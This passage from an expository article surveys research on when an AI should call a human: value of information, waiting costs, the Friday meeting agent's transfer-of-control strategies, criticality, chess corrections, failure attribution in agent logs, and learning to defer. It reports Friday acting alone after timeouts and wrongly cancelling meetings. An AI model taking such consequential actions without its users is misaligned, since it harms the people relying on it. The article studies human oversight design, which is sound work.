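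Sarne and Grosz also tested the assistant in a real-time simulation with a simulated commander. Plans improved greatly when the answers changed them. Many calls changed nothing and lowered the score because of the interruption. The overall effect was still positive because the gains were much larger than the losses, as at the bridge. They published no figures for the gains or losses, so how much the calls helped is unknown.

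### What waiting costs

The 80% observer at the bridge was worth 8.8 points. Suppose their answer takes 30 seconds. If each second of waiting subtracts 0.1 points, the call has a net gain of 8.8 − 3 = 5.8 points. At 0.4 points per second, the wait subtracts 12 points and the call has a net loss of 3.2. The call breaks even at about 0.29 points per second. So even if two vehicles are equally unsure of the way ahead, waiting for an operator could be worthwhile for one that is parked but not for one that is blocking an ambulance.

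How much a robot loses by waiting for an answer also depends on what it can do in the meantime. In *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2012) studied a simulated agent that assembles a machine from three components. Each component comes in three types, and the agent is unsure which types the user wants. It can ask one question, and the answer arrives two steps later. Choosing a component takes one step and choosing its type takes another, so the job takes at least six steps. Each step before the machine is finished reduces the agent's reward by 0.2, and the agent can't change a component once it has set the type.

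The agent has to choose a question and a plan for the waiting time. The value of a combination is

cost of asking + expected reward while waiting + expected value of continuing once the answer arrives

where the cost of asking is zero or negative. Cohn and colleagues compared several approaches over 180 trials with a simulated user who always answered correctly. Asking the best question and then doing nothing until the answer came was the worst, and did worse even than never asking. The question itself was free, but the two extra steps cost more than the answer was worth.

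Asking and carrying on with the original plan was better, but the agent sometimes had to settle for a less useful question because the answer to a more useful one would have come after it had set the type of the component it concerned. Choosing the question and the plan together worked best. The agent asked about a component it was unsure of, worked on the ones it was surer of, and returned to the first when it had the answer.

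This result depends on the agent having other useful work to do. A delivery robot stuck at a locked door may have none, and then the whole delay is lost time.

### What to do if no answer comes

When response times vary, the average can be misleading. Suppose the vehicle loses 0.4 points for each second it waits, and the bridge observer answers after 5 seconds half the time and after 55 seconds the other half. The average is still 30 seconds, so a vehicle that always waits for the answer loses an average of 3.2 points per call. Calling becomes worthwhile if the vehicle gives up after 5 seconds, because it then gains 8.8 − 2 = 6.8 points half the time and loses 2 the other half, for an average gain of 2.4.

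Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, learned about time limits from software agents that managed meetings for their research group at the University of Southern California. If a user was running late, their agent, called Friday, had to decide whether to delay the meeting, cancel it or ask the user.

In the first version, Friday learned from users' past answers when to ask and when to act alone. If it asked and the user didn't reply, it waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. Scerri and colleagues then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided by itself. This worked better, but one copy of Friday reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting. Another delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

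A fixed time limit fails when the agent's own decision could have very bad consequences. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with *transfer-of-control strategies*, which are sequences of steps planned in advance. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. D stands for a change that allows more time, such as delaying a meeting by 15 minutes. Under the strategy HDA, the agent would ask the human, delay the meeting if there was no reply, and make the decision itself if there was still no reply.

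To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues estimate how good each party's decision would be, how likely the user is to reply at each moment, and how much the delay costs everyone else. The expected utility of asking the user and waiting is

Σ over reply times of P(reply at that time) × (quality of the user's decision − cost of waiting until then)

If a strategy later returns the decision to the agent, its formula needs an extra term for cases where the user hasn't replied by then. The agent should take the decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the user's decision over its own.

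If the user is equally likely to reply in any given minute, and each minute of delay does the same harm, then a wait that was worthwhile at the start is still worthwhile after an hour of silence. Taking the decision back makes sense when each extra minute does more harm than the last, as it does when more people arrive at a meeting, or when a longer silence makes a reply less likely.

Buying time works best when the chance of a reply is moderate, because the extra time is unnecessary if the user will almost certainly answer soon and wasted if they almost certainly won't.

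The later version of Friday used a Markov decision process with 2,800 states for each meeting, and it could not delay the same meeting more than three times. Users could add rules, such as forbidding Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were moved, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes on its own.

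This is the only system described here that dealt with real people who were busy, absent or slow. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version consistently made sensible decisions, but they both designed and used the system. The figures cover how often Friday acted alone but not how often the user would have decided better.

### Modelling the operator

All of these calculations need a prediction of what the operator will do. Response time is probably the easiest part to estimate, because a system can record it. But it can vary so much with the device and the question that a single average for each user would be wrong in almost every case. Scerri and colleagues found that users took about five minutes to reply at their workstations, about an hour on a handheld device, and about two days when the question was whether to give a research talk.

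Accuracy is harder. Friday assumed that any reply it got was correct, and so did most of the simulations. The exception is the 2011 comparison, in which Cohn and colleagues allow for an operator who makes mistakes. They assume that

P(operator chooses an action) ∝ exp(α × value of the action)

where a higher α means a more reliable operator. Suppose one action is worth 1 and the only other is worth 0.9. With α = 40, the value they used for the driving test, the operator picks the better action 98% of the time. With α = 5, they do so only 62% of the time.

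Under this formula, an operator is least likely to choose the actions with the worst consequences. That assumption is reasonable for someone who understands the situation and is choosing between two similar routes. It doesn't describe an operator who mistakes a flooded road for a dry one and confidently sends the robot into the water.

Sometimes the operator can't do the task at all. If a robot's camera sends a picture too dark for anyone to make out, calling the operator takes time and doesn't help. The robot might do better to move closer, take another picture and then ask. To make that choice, it has to predict how well the operator would do the task with each picture.

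A *competence-aware system* learns from human feedback how much it can do on its own. For example, a delivery robot might propose each road crossing to its operator. If the operator approves 99 of 100 proposals in daylight but only 60 of 100 at night, the robot can start crossing by itself during the day and keep asking after dark.

Such feedback measures whether the operator agrees with the robot. As the bail study showed, we cannot tell from disagreement whose decision leads to a better result. If the operator rejects safe crossings at night out of caution, the robot will learn to make needless calls. It can also learn the wrong lesson from too few examples. The first version of Friday, which learned from its users in a similar way, cancelled one user's meeting with the division director because it had over-generalised from past cases.

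The exploring robot of Jiang and colleagues takes a more recent approach and learns the effect of help directly. Its designers didn't have to specify an operator's accuracy or response time, but its predictions may stop being reliable if a different operator takes over.

When several robots share an operator, each call also delays the others. Suppose robot A has a question worth 8.8 points that takes 60 seconds to answer, and robot B has one worth 5 points that takes 20 seconds. Each robot loses 0.1 points for every second it waits.

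| Order | Robot A | Robot B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 8.8 − 6 = 2.8 | 0 (acts alone, since waiting 80 seconds would cost 8) | 2.8 |
| B first | 8.8 − 8 = 0.8 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 3.8 |

Ranking the questions by value alone would put A first and lose a point. If robots bid for an operator's time, their bids therefore need to reflect how valuable the answer is, how long the question will take, and how quickly waiting becomes harmful.

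## Which decisions in a long task are worth a person's attention?

An operator responsible for many machines can review only a few of their choices. To find the ones that matter most, researchers often calculate *criticality*, which is how much the choice at one step affects the final result.

### Measuring what is at stake

Suppose a machine takes a particular action now and then carries on as it normally would. The expected final result is the *Q-value* of that action. Criticality is the spread between the best and worst Q-values at a step:

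criticality = max over actions of Q(action) − min over actions of Q(action)

A delivery robot crossing an empty car park might arrive 95% of the time whichever side of a pillar it takes, so the criticality of that choice is zero. If one side leads to a flight of steps and taking it cuts the robot's arrival rate to 15%, the criticality is 80 percentage points.

Lisa Torrey and Matthew Taylor used this spread to ration advice in *Teaching on a Budget* (2013). A teacher program could suggest a limited number of moves to a student program learning to play Pac-Man. One method gave advice whenever the spread was above a threshold. Another also checked the move the student was about to make, and saved the advice if that move was already good. The same amount of advice affected the student's learning differently depending on when the teacher gave it.

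In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), Sandy Huang and colleagues showed people the situations in which the choice of action mattered a lot according to a robot's policy. In their user studies, this helped people decide whether to deploy the policy and when to take control from it.

One measure of how critical a decision is compares the best action with the average action instead of the worst. Comparing with the worst would rate nearly every moment of driving on a mountain road as critical, because the driver could steer off the edge at any time. If nine of ten actions succeed 90% of the time and the tenth succeeds 10% of the time, the gap between best and worst is 80 points, but the gap between best and average is only 8. If one action succeeds 90% of the time and the other nine succeed 10% of the time, the first gap is still 80 points, but the second is 72.

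People can also rate criticality themselves. In *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Yitzhak Spielberg and Amos Azaria had a human trainer rate how much the choice of action mattered in each state. The ratings determined how many steps of later reward the learning program included when it updated its Q-values.

In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander Grushin and colleagues (2024) wanted a measure they could check against results, so they defined criticality as the expected drop in reward if an agent takes a number of random actions in a row before returning to its policy. The safety margin is how many random actions the agent can take before the loss is likely to exceed a chosen limit. For an agent playing the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of losses fell within the 5% of decisions with the lowest margins. Grushin and colleagues suggest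 that supervising those 5% could prevent about half of the agent's errors. The supervisor would have to see a better action each time and take it in time.

### Why a large spread is not enough

Suppose an AI has to choose between two actions at each of two steps.

| | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|
| Best action succeeds | 90% | 70% |
| Worst action succeeds | 10% | 50% |
| AI's own choice succeeds | 90% | 50% |
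| Criticality | 80 points | 20 points |
| Most a person could add | 0 points | 20 points |

A rule based on criticality would call a person at step A, where the AI already picks the best action. The person can't improve on that, and if they chose the worst action 5% of the time, they would lower the success rate by 0.05 × 80 = 4 points. At step B, a person who finds the best action 60% of the time, and otherwise agrees with the AI, would raise the success rate by 0.6 × 20 = 12 points.

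The value of a person's choice at any step is

gain = Σ over actions of P(person picks action) × Q(action) − Q(AI's choice)

The gain from a person's intervention can't exceed the decision's criticality, which is the spread in outcomes across the available choices. A low spread is therefore a good reason not to call anyone, but a high spread shows only that a bad choice is possible.

Suppose step B also has a third action that succeeds 20% of the time, and a person who misses the best action picks this one instead of agreeing with the AI. The success rate with the person is then 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%, the same as without them. Adding the third action raises the criticality from 20 points to 50 but lowers the value of the call from 12 points to zero.

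An AI usually can't find steps like B from its own Q-values. If those values had reflected the other action's 70% success rate, the AI would have taken that action. An AI that always takes the action with the highest Q-value will calculate that nobody could improve on its choice, unless it also allows for errors in those values. Evidence of a better action has to come from elsewhere, such as records of past outcomes or a separate model.

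### Correcting a chess player

Chess offers plenty of such evidence, because websites store millions of games along with their results. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, used it to study an AI that can overrule a human player on a limited number of moves. The gain from a single correction is

gain = Q(position, move) − V(position)

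where Q is the expected result if the AI makes the move and the player then finishes the game, and V is the expected result if the player makes this move as well. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

The best correction to a move depends on who plays the rest of the game. In a made-up example, a sacrifice wins 95% of the time with perfect play afterward, and a simple exchange wins 80%. A beginner who misses the follow-up to the sacrifice wins 40% of the time after it, but 60% after the exchange. An assistant that can correct only one of the beginner's moves should therefore choose the exchange.

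Narayanan and colleagues trained a model on 256 million positions from Lichess, an online chess site. Given a position and a player's rating, the model predicts which move the player will make and how the game will end. They used it to compare the player's own move with two corrections. One was the move ranked highest by Stockfish, a chess program that assumes perfect play from then on. The other, which they call Valuemax, was the move with the highest expected result if the player finishes the game.

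The first test of single corrections was a simulation with 100,000 positions at each of five ratings, in which the trained model stood in for the players. Valuemax won more often than Stockfish at every rating. Its advantage was over 2 percentage points for weak players (rated 800) and about 0.3 points for very strong players (rated 2400).

The results changed when the AI could make many corrections in a game. For players rated 800, Valuemax outperformed Stockfish even when the AI made half of the moves. For players rated 2400, it did so only when the AI made up to about 5% of the moves. The more moves the AI makes, the less the result depends on the player's weaknesses, and the more sense it makes to assume strong play.

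Twenty real players then played 600 games against the model. Each game began from the position just after a human, Stockfish or Valuemax move. Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after a Valuemax move than after either alternative. In the lowest-rated group, the difference between the methods was more than 35 points. Among players rated 2000 to 2400, Valuemax did no better than Stockfish, although the model had predicted an advantage of at least 20 points.

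This is good evidence that a correction should suit the person who has to follow it up. It doesn't show how much a typical correction is worth, because Narayanan and colleagues chose positions where the model predicted a large advantage for Valuemax. Participants also could not reject a move.

The experiment also didn't test when to step in, since the positions were fixed beforehand. With only one correction available, the AI has to compare the gain from using it now with the expected gain from saving it. Suppose a correction would add 12 points now, while at the next step it would have a 50% chance of adding 30 points and would otherwise add 4. Waiting would add 17 points on average, so the AI should wait. If the chance of the 30-point gain were only 20%, the average would be 9.2 and the AI should correct the move now.

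### When a person corrects the AI

Much of this also applies to an AI that acts alone and can call a person. If the person makes one choice and the AI then resumes, the best choice depends on what the AI can do next. An experienced driver might send a delivery robot down a narrow alley that they could easily get through themselves. If the robot is likely to get stuck there, the longer route by road is better. Like Stockfish, the driver has chosen a move that would suit a more capable player.

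Like the chess assistant, an AI that can call a person has to consider whether to save its help for a later decision. But the chess assistant calculates its correction before deciding whether to intervene, so it can evaluate the exact move it would contribute. An AI that calls a person has to average over the person's likely choices, as the vehicle at the bridge did with the observer's answers.

Narayanan and colleagues used a huge record of human play to predict how a player would continue. A designer may instead be able to run an AI agent many times from the same point and count how often it succeeds, which estimates more directly how the AI would continue. Predicting what the person would do is harder, because few organisations will have millions of records of someone correcting their system.

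### Finding the decisive step after a failure

Studying failed tasks is one way to learn where a person might have helped. The ideal test would return to each step, change the AI's choice, and see whether the task then succeeds.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this idea into a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 failures by teams of *language-model agents*, programs that use a language model to choose actions such as searching the web or running code. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, only the earliest counts as decisive.

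Three experts judged which mistake was decisive by reading the logs rather than rerunning the tasks. This took them 84 hours altogether. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers, and they settled these cases by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same steps. The best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Picking steps at random would have scored about 11.6% on the same basis. The best method for finding steps went through each log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it detected. Accuracy fell as the logs got longer and was close to zero for those with around 100 steps.

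An approximate answer can still be useful if a person will look at the log anyway. On the longer logs, which came from a hand-built team of agents, a method that processed the whole log at once found the exact step about 4% of the time but came within five steps of it 43% of the time.

Most of these tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and later methods have done much better. *FALAT* (2026) reports 46.0% accuracy in identifying the exact step on runs by automatically generated teams and 29.1% on runs by hand-built ones. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 50.0% overall for a method that narrows the log to a few candidate steps before judging them. Asking a model directly is still unreliable, and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes language models' performance on this task as poor.

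High scores on such benchmarks don't always require understanding the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always naming the last step as the faulty one was right 88% of the time on one set of customer-service tasks and 96% on another. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined a benchmark whose creators had inserted the errors, leaving no written reasoning after the faulty step. Picking the last step with any written reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time.

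Even a correct label may point to the wrong moment to call in a person. The Who&When definition assumes that the agents act correctly after the correction, and Stockfish's evaluations rest on the same assumption about a chess player. If the real agents would make another serious mistake ten steps later, correcting the "decisive" step would not have rescued the task.

### Replaying the task with one choice changed

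Replay avoids this assumption by letting the same agent continue after the change. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that tries several replacements for a step and recalculates the steps that depend on it. The step counts as responsible if at least one replacement turns the failure into a success.

When an agent behaves differently from run to run, a single success may be luck. If it has a 10% chance of succeeding on any rerun, it will succeed at least once in five reruns about 41% of the time, even if none of the changes made in those reruns helps. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore reruns the agent many times and measures how much a change shifts the distribution of results.

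Shah's method can also divide the credit between steps that work together. Suppose an agent copies the wrong address and later skips the check that would have caught it. Correcting either mistake would save the task, so there is no single decisive step. In a test on an artificial model with two interacting steps, the method gave them almost equal credit, 0.44 and 0.45, and gave a third step almost none.

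Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, compare each change with a placebo, which means rerunning the agent from the same step with its original action:

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

Canale and Soulis studied agents that work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and answer customers. The researchers collected 62 failures that the agents repeated reliably, averaging 66 steps each. They asked 13 language models to choose one step in each failed run and replace the action there. The researchers then reran the agent five times with the new action and five times with the original one.

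As a placebo, Canale and Soulis restarted the agents from a random step without changing anything, and 27.7% of the runs succeeded. Without this comparison, they could have credited those successes to a useless diagnosis.

In one run, the agent failed because its email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Seven models replaced the email at step 43, which raised the success rate by 80 percentage points, from one in five reruns with the placebo to all five. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier, which lowered the success rate by 60 points, from three in five reruns with the original refund to none.

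The best model improved the success rate by an average of 51.3 points, but the differences between the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably. For five of the 62 failures, no model found a single action that led to success in any rerun. Calling in a person once during those runs might not have led to success either.

Replaying a decision is much easier in a simulated shop than in a real flooded street, but even a simulator can fail to restore the original situation exactly. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found that copies of a simulated task that seemed identical to the original behaved differently until the researchers also restored its random-number generator.

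### Spotting the step while the task is running

Diagnosing a failure afterwards is easier because the outcome is known. Canale and Soulis also tested five models as live supervisors, which had to decide without knowing how the run would end. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it. Runs averaged 17 such actions, and the supervisor could intervene only once. They mixed the 62 failures with 25 runs that were heading for success.

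Four of the models had also diagnosed the same failures afterwards. The figures below are the average percentage-point improvements in success rate on those 62 runs.

| Model | Diagnosing afterwards | Intervening live |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 |

Only the drop for GPT-6.1 Sol was statistically significant. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions on failing runs told the agent to read something, such as a document or an order. The agent could still make the same mistake afterward. The model placed its correction closer to the mistake when it had information that the run had failed.

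The supervisors, all language models, were good at telling which runs needed help. Each intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, and none intervened in more than 8 of the 25 successful ones. Yet their interventions raised the success rate on failing runs by only 31 to 46 percentage points, so they mostly had difficulty choosing when to intervene and what correction to make. Human supervisors might have different strengths.

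### Input at every step, at a few steps or at none

A designer can also decide in advance when to ask for human input. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared several schedules for human input to a system that carries out machine-learning research in 23 stages, from choosing a question to writing the paper. They ran the system on ten topics under each schedule and scored the papers from 1 to 10, counting 5 or more as an acceptance.

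| Schedule | When input arrives | Papers completed | Average score | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | never | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | 3 fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | 3 early stages | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | 3 late stages | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| CoPilot | those 6 early and late stages | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | 8 phase boundaries | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
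| Step-by-Step | all 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that human input at a few important points works better than either full automation or input at every stage. They report acceptance rates of 87.5% for CoPilot, 50% for Step-by-Step and 25% for Full-Auto, but these rates exclude topics on which the system produced no valid paper. Across all ten topics, CoPilot had seven papers accepted and Step-by-Step had five, a much smaller difference.

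The "human" guidance and approvals were scripted, with no live people taking part, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when researchers get tired or give bad advice. Most of the extra input in Step-by-Step was approval to continue. Liu and colleagues argue that these approvals added noise, but it isn't obvious why approving a stage should make a paper worse.

Chance may explain part of the gap. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues ran the fully automatic system three times on each topic and kept the best paper. Those papers averaged 5.62, higher than Step-by-Step scored in a single run with input at every stage. This large gain from rerunning suggests that scores vary a lot between runs, and each schedule was tested on only ten topics.

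One of the topics shows how the timing of human input can matter. The system was comparing methods of cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will perform on new data. Without guidance, it recorded exactly zero error for all eight methods and still wrote a paper. The CoPilot guidance was to check whether the methods gave different results. The new experiment found differences, and the paper's score rose from 4 to 8. Advice given only at the writing stage could not have supplied the missing results.

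Early and late input also seem to have worked better together than separately. Compared with Full-Auto, early input alone raised the average score by 0.25, late input alone by 1.05, and CoPilot, which combined them, by 3.24. With so few topics, the exact figures mean little, but the pattern is plausible because a sound experiment is of limited use if it is reported wrongly in the paper. A system that evaluates one call for human input at a time, as expected myopic gain does, could reject an early call that would improve the result if someone also checked the paper at the end.

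## Where does the person know something the AI does not?

If an AI always takes the action it rates highest, its ratings can't show where a person would do better. Records of past cases can show this if they contain the information the AI had, the person's decision and the right answer. With enough of these records, a designer can train a system to predict whether the AI or the person is more likely to be right about a new case, and to assign the case accordingly. Researchers call this *learning to defer*.

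### Comparing two chances of being right

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer as an improvement on *rejection learning*, in which an AI may decline to decide a case in return for a fixed penalty. A fixed penalty treats the person as equally reliable on every case. Madras and colleagues replace it with the person's own losses, so that training minimises

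AI's losses on the cases it keeps + person's losses on the cases it passes on

They give the example of an AI that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is bad at spotting melanomas without pigment. Under rejection learning, the AI would pass possible cases of this kind to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the AI should decide despite its low confidence.

When a decision is simply right or wrong, the fewest errors come from calling the person whenever

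P(person is right | what the AI sees) ≥ P(AI is right | what the AI sees)

as Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove. If calls have a cost, the person's advantage has to be larger than that cost.

Suppose an AI helps a human moderator remove abusive posts. The AI has a 60% chance of correctly judging a post full of slang, and the moderator has a 55% chance. For a post that quotes a local politician, the AI has an 85% chance and the moderator has a 95% chance. The AI should ask the moderator only about the political post, where asking would raise the chance of a correct decision by ten percentage points. Asking about the slang post would lower it by five.

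As with the blurred and sharp images, a rule based on the AI's confidence can't get both posts right, because any threshold high enough to trigger a call about the political post also triggers one about the slang post.

Mozannar and Sontag train an AI to compare the two chances by adding "defer" to its list of possible answers. For each past case, training raises the score of the correct answer. If the person was right about that case, training also raises the score of "defer". With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores settle at

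score of an answer = P(answer is correct) / (1 + P(person is right))

score of "defer" = P(person is right) / (1 + P(person is right))

For the slang, the AI's best answer scores 0.60/1.55, or 39%, and "defer" scores 35%, so the AI decides. For the political post, the best answer scores 44% and "defer" scores 49%, so the AI calls the moderator. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later work that extends the method to several experts. A company with a team of remote operators could then send each question to the operator most likely to answer it well.

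The AI can only sort cases by features it can detect. The moderator may recognise coded insults that the AI cannot distinguish from ordinary place names. The AI can learn that the moderator does well on posts with place names in general, but not which of those posts contain an insult.

### Training the AI around the person

In the study of retinal photographs, Raghu and colleagues used separate networks to predict the algorithm's errors and the doctors' errors. Mozannar and Sontag point out that the AI in this approach learns its main task without regard to what the person is good at. If it can't learn everything, it may use its capacity on cases the person would have handled anyway.

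Suppose 60% of posts are in English and 40% are in Welsh. The moderator judges 98% of English posts correctly but only 55% of Welsh ones. The AI is small, and can learn to judge one language with 90% accuracy but the other with only 60%.

| | AI trained alone | AI trained with the moderator in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Language the AI learns well | English | Welsh |
| AI's accuracy without the moderator | 78% | 72% |
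| Accuracy when the moderator takes the English posts | 82.8% | 94.8% |

An AI trained alone learns English because most posts are in English, but this skill is wasted because the moderator is even better at English. If the AI is trained alongside the moderator, it learns Welsh, and the two together make far fewer mistakes with the same number of calls.

The specialised AI does worse when nobody answers. Its advantage should also shrink as models become able to learn both languages, and Mozannar and Sontag expect the largest gains when data or model capacity is limited.

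### Tests with simulated people and real clinicians

Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer on records of criminal defendants and of patients, using a second program in place of the human decision-maker. For the defendants, the task was to predict who would reoffend. The second program also had data on who had gone on to reoffend violently, which in those cases revealed the answer. To make this program unreliable, they flipped its decisions about younger defendants 30% of the time, leaving it less accurate overall than the AI.

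The AI learned to hand the simulated person more of the cases involving older defendants and fewer involving younger ones. The best combinations were more accurate than either the AI or the simulated person alone. In another test, the simulated person was strongly biased against one group, and the AI adjusted how often it deferred for each group to counteract the bias. These experiments show that the method can find a weakness that researchers planted, but real people's weaknesses may be less regular and harder to find.

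Real doctors graded the retinal photographs. Raghu and colleagues found that doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm on only about 5% of the photographs, so a system that calls a doctor has to pick out a small minority of cases. Ranking the photographs by the true difference in errors worked significantly better than ranking them by the predicted difference. Better prediction could therefore have improved the results further without any change to the algorithm's diagnoses or the doctors' skill.

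The difficulty may come partly from how the network learned about human error. Raghu and colleagues trained it to predict whether doctors would disagree. Disagreement is a reasonable substitute for error when the right answer is unavailable, but it misses cases where the doctors all make the same mistake.

The predictions were better than the algorithm's own uncertainty at identifying photographs that needed no doctor. Using the predictions, 44% of the photographs could be set apart as a group on which the algorithm made no errors, compared with 35% using its uncertainty.

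*Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2023) applies the idea to medical screening with a system called CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). For each past case, CoDoC needs a diagnostic AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. From these, it learns at which scores to accept the AI's answer and at which to rely on the clinicians.

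In UK breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a set procedure settles disagreements. On past records from this programme, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

These are large gains, but they come from combining decisions that clinicians had already made in their normal work. Clinicians who saw only the cases CoDoC sent them might behave differently. CoDoC also handles any two patients with the same AI score the same way. Madras and colleagues note that a system that defers based only on the AI's output can't adapt to a person who is more reliable with some groups than others.

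A randomised trial in Sweden tested a simpler way of dividing the work on new patients. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) report on its first 80,000 women in *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Screen Reading versus Standard Double Reading*. An AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

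With the AI, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The trial is good evidence that an AI can help direct radiologists' attention, but weaker evidence for learning to defer, because the system allocated readings by cancer risk and didn't predict where radiologists would do better. The radiologists could also see the AI's findings, which may explain some of the extra cancers they found.

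### When a less accurate person still knows more

Learning to defer gives the whole decision to either the AI or the person. If the person is less accurate on every kind of case, it never calls them, even if they know something useful. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show how this can happen with a simple model:

outcome = X + U + noise

The algorithm is given X, which might be a patient's test results, and uses it perfectly. The expert sees both X and U, which might be what the patient says in conversation, but notices only whether each is positive or negative, and adds some random error. Even though the algorithm can easily be more accurate, the expert's judgement contains information about U that no algorithm could extract from X.

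To test whether real experts have such information, Alur and colleagues compare the experts' judgements on cases where an algorithm's inputs are nearly identical. For example, a doctor might see two patients with identical records and admit only the one who turns out to need hospital care. If the doctor used only the record, plus some random variation, they would have been equally likely to admit the wrong one. One correct choice could therefore be chance, but over ten such pairs, a doctor with no extra information would pick the right patient at least nine times only about 1% of the time.

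The full test works as follows:

1. Match the cases into pairs whose records are as similar as possible.
2. Measure the total error of the expert's judgements.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two judgements, then measure the total error again.
4. Repeat the third step many times and count how often the shuffled judgements do as well as the real ones.

If they rarely do, the expert probably knows something that isn't in the records.

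Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. They compared the doctors' decisions with a common risk score that uses nine inputs. The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors at identifying who needed hospital care, but the test gave strong evidence that the doctors' decisions contained information that the nine inputs did not. A hospital that replaced the doctors with the score because of its accuracy would lose that information.

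The result holds for any algorithm that uses only those nine inputs, however sophisticated. A system that also read the doctors' notes might learn some of what the doctors knew.

Imperfect matching is the main threat to the test. If one patient in a pair has slightly worse blood results and the doctor reacts to them, the doctor may appear to have private information when they are only reading the record closely. Alur and colleagues prove that the chance of a false alarm is at most

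significance level + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1)

where L is the number of pairs, K is the number of shuffled datasets, and ε is how far the worst-matched pair departs from a fair coin toss. Even with an ε of only 0.001, 100 pairs raise the limit by 9.5 percentage points. More pairs give the test more data, but they also give small mismatches more opportunity to mislead it.

A designer can also run the test with the AI's prediction as the only input, to see whether the person adds anything to that particular AI. A positive result could mean that the person has extra information or makes better use of information the AI already had. Either would be a reason to consider calling them.

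The test doesn't show how much the person adds, or in which cases. In *Distinguishing the Indistinguishable*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) propose a way to incorporate human judgements into an algorithm's predictions on cases that people can tell apart and the algorithm can't. Like the observer at the bridge, the person then contributes a piece of evidence instead of taking over the decision.

### Measuring how much each side knows

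In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure what a person or an AI adds. They imagine a perfectly rational decision-maker who has learned from past cases how every piece of information relates to the outcome. The *information value* of a piece of information is how much it would raise this decision-maker's average payoff, compared with having no information. Its *complementary value* is how much it would raise that payoff if the decision-maker already had some other information. Both the new information and the existing information can be recorded decisions, so the complementary value of people's decisions, given an AI's predictions, corresponds to Amin and colleagues' v(H | A).

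Information value is different from accuracy. If someone judging whether videos were genuine or fake got every one wrong, their accuracy would be zero, but their decisions would have the highest possible information value because the ideal decision-maker would reverse them. A learning-to-defer system would never defer to this person, even though their answers would reveal which videos were fake.

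Guo and colleagues applied the measures to an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes (videos manipulated by software). Participants first gave the probability that a video was fake, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer, according to an earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024).

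The payoff was one minus the squared difference between the stated probability that a video was fake and the truth (1 for fake, 0 for genuine). The total possible information value was what the ideal decision-maker could gain from everything recorded: the AI's predictions, the unaided human decisions and seven features of each video, such as blurriness or a flickering face.

| Information available to the ideal decision-maker | Share of possible information value |
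|---|---|
| AI's predictions | about 65% |
| Decisions people made without the AI | about 15% |
| Decisions people made after seeing the AI's prediction | about 30% |

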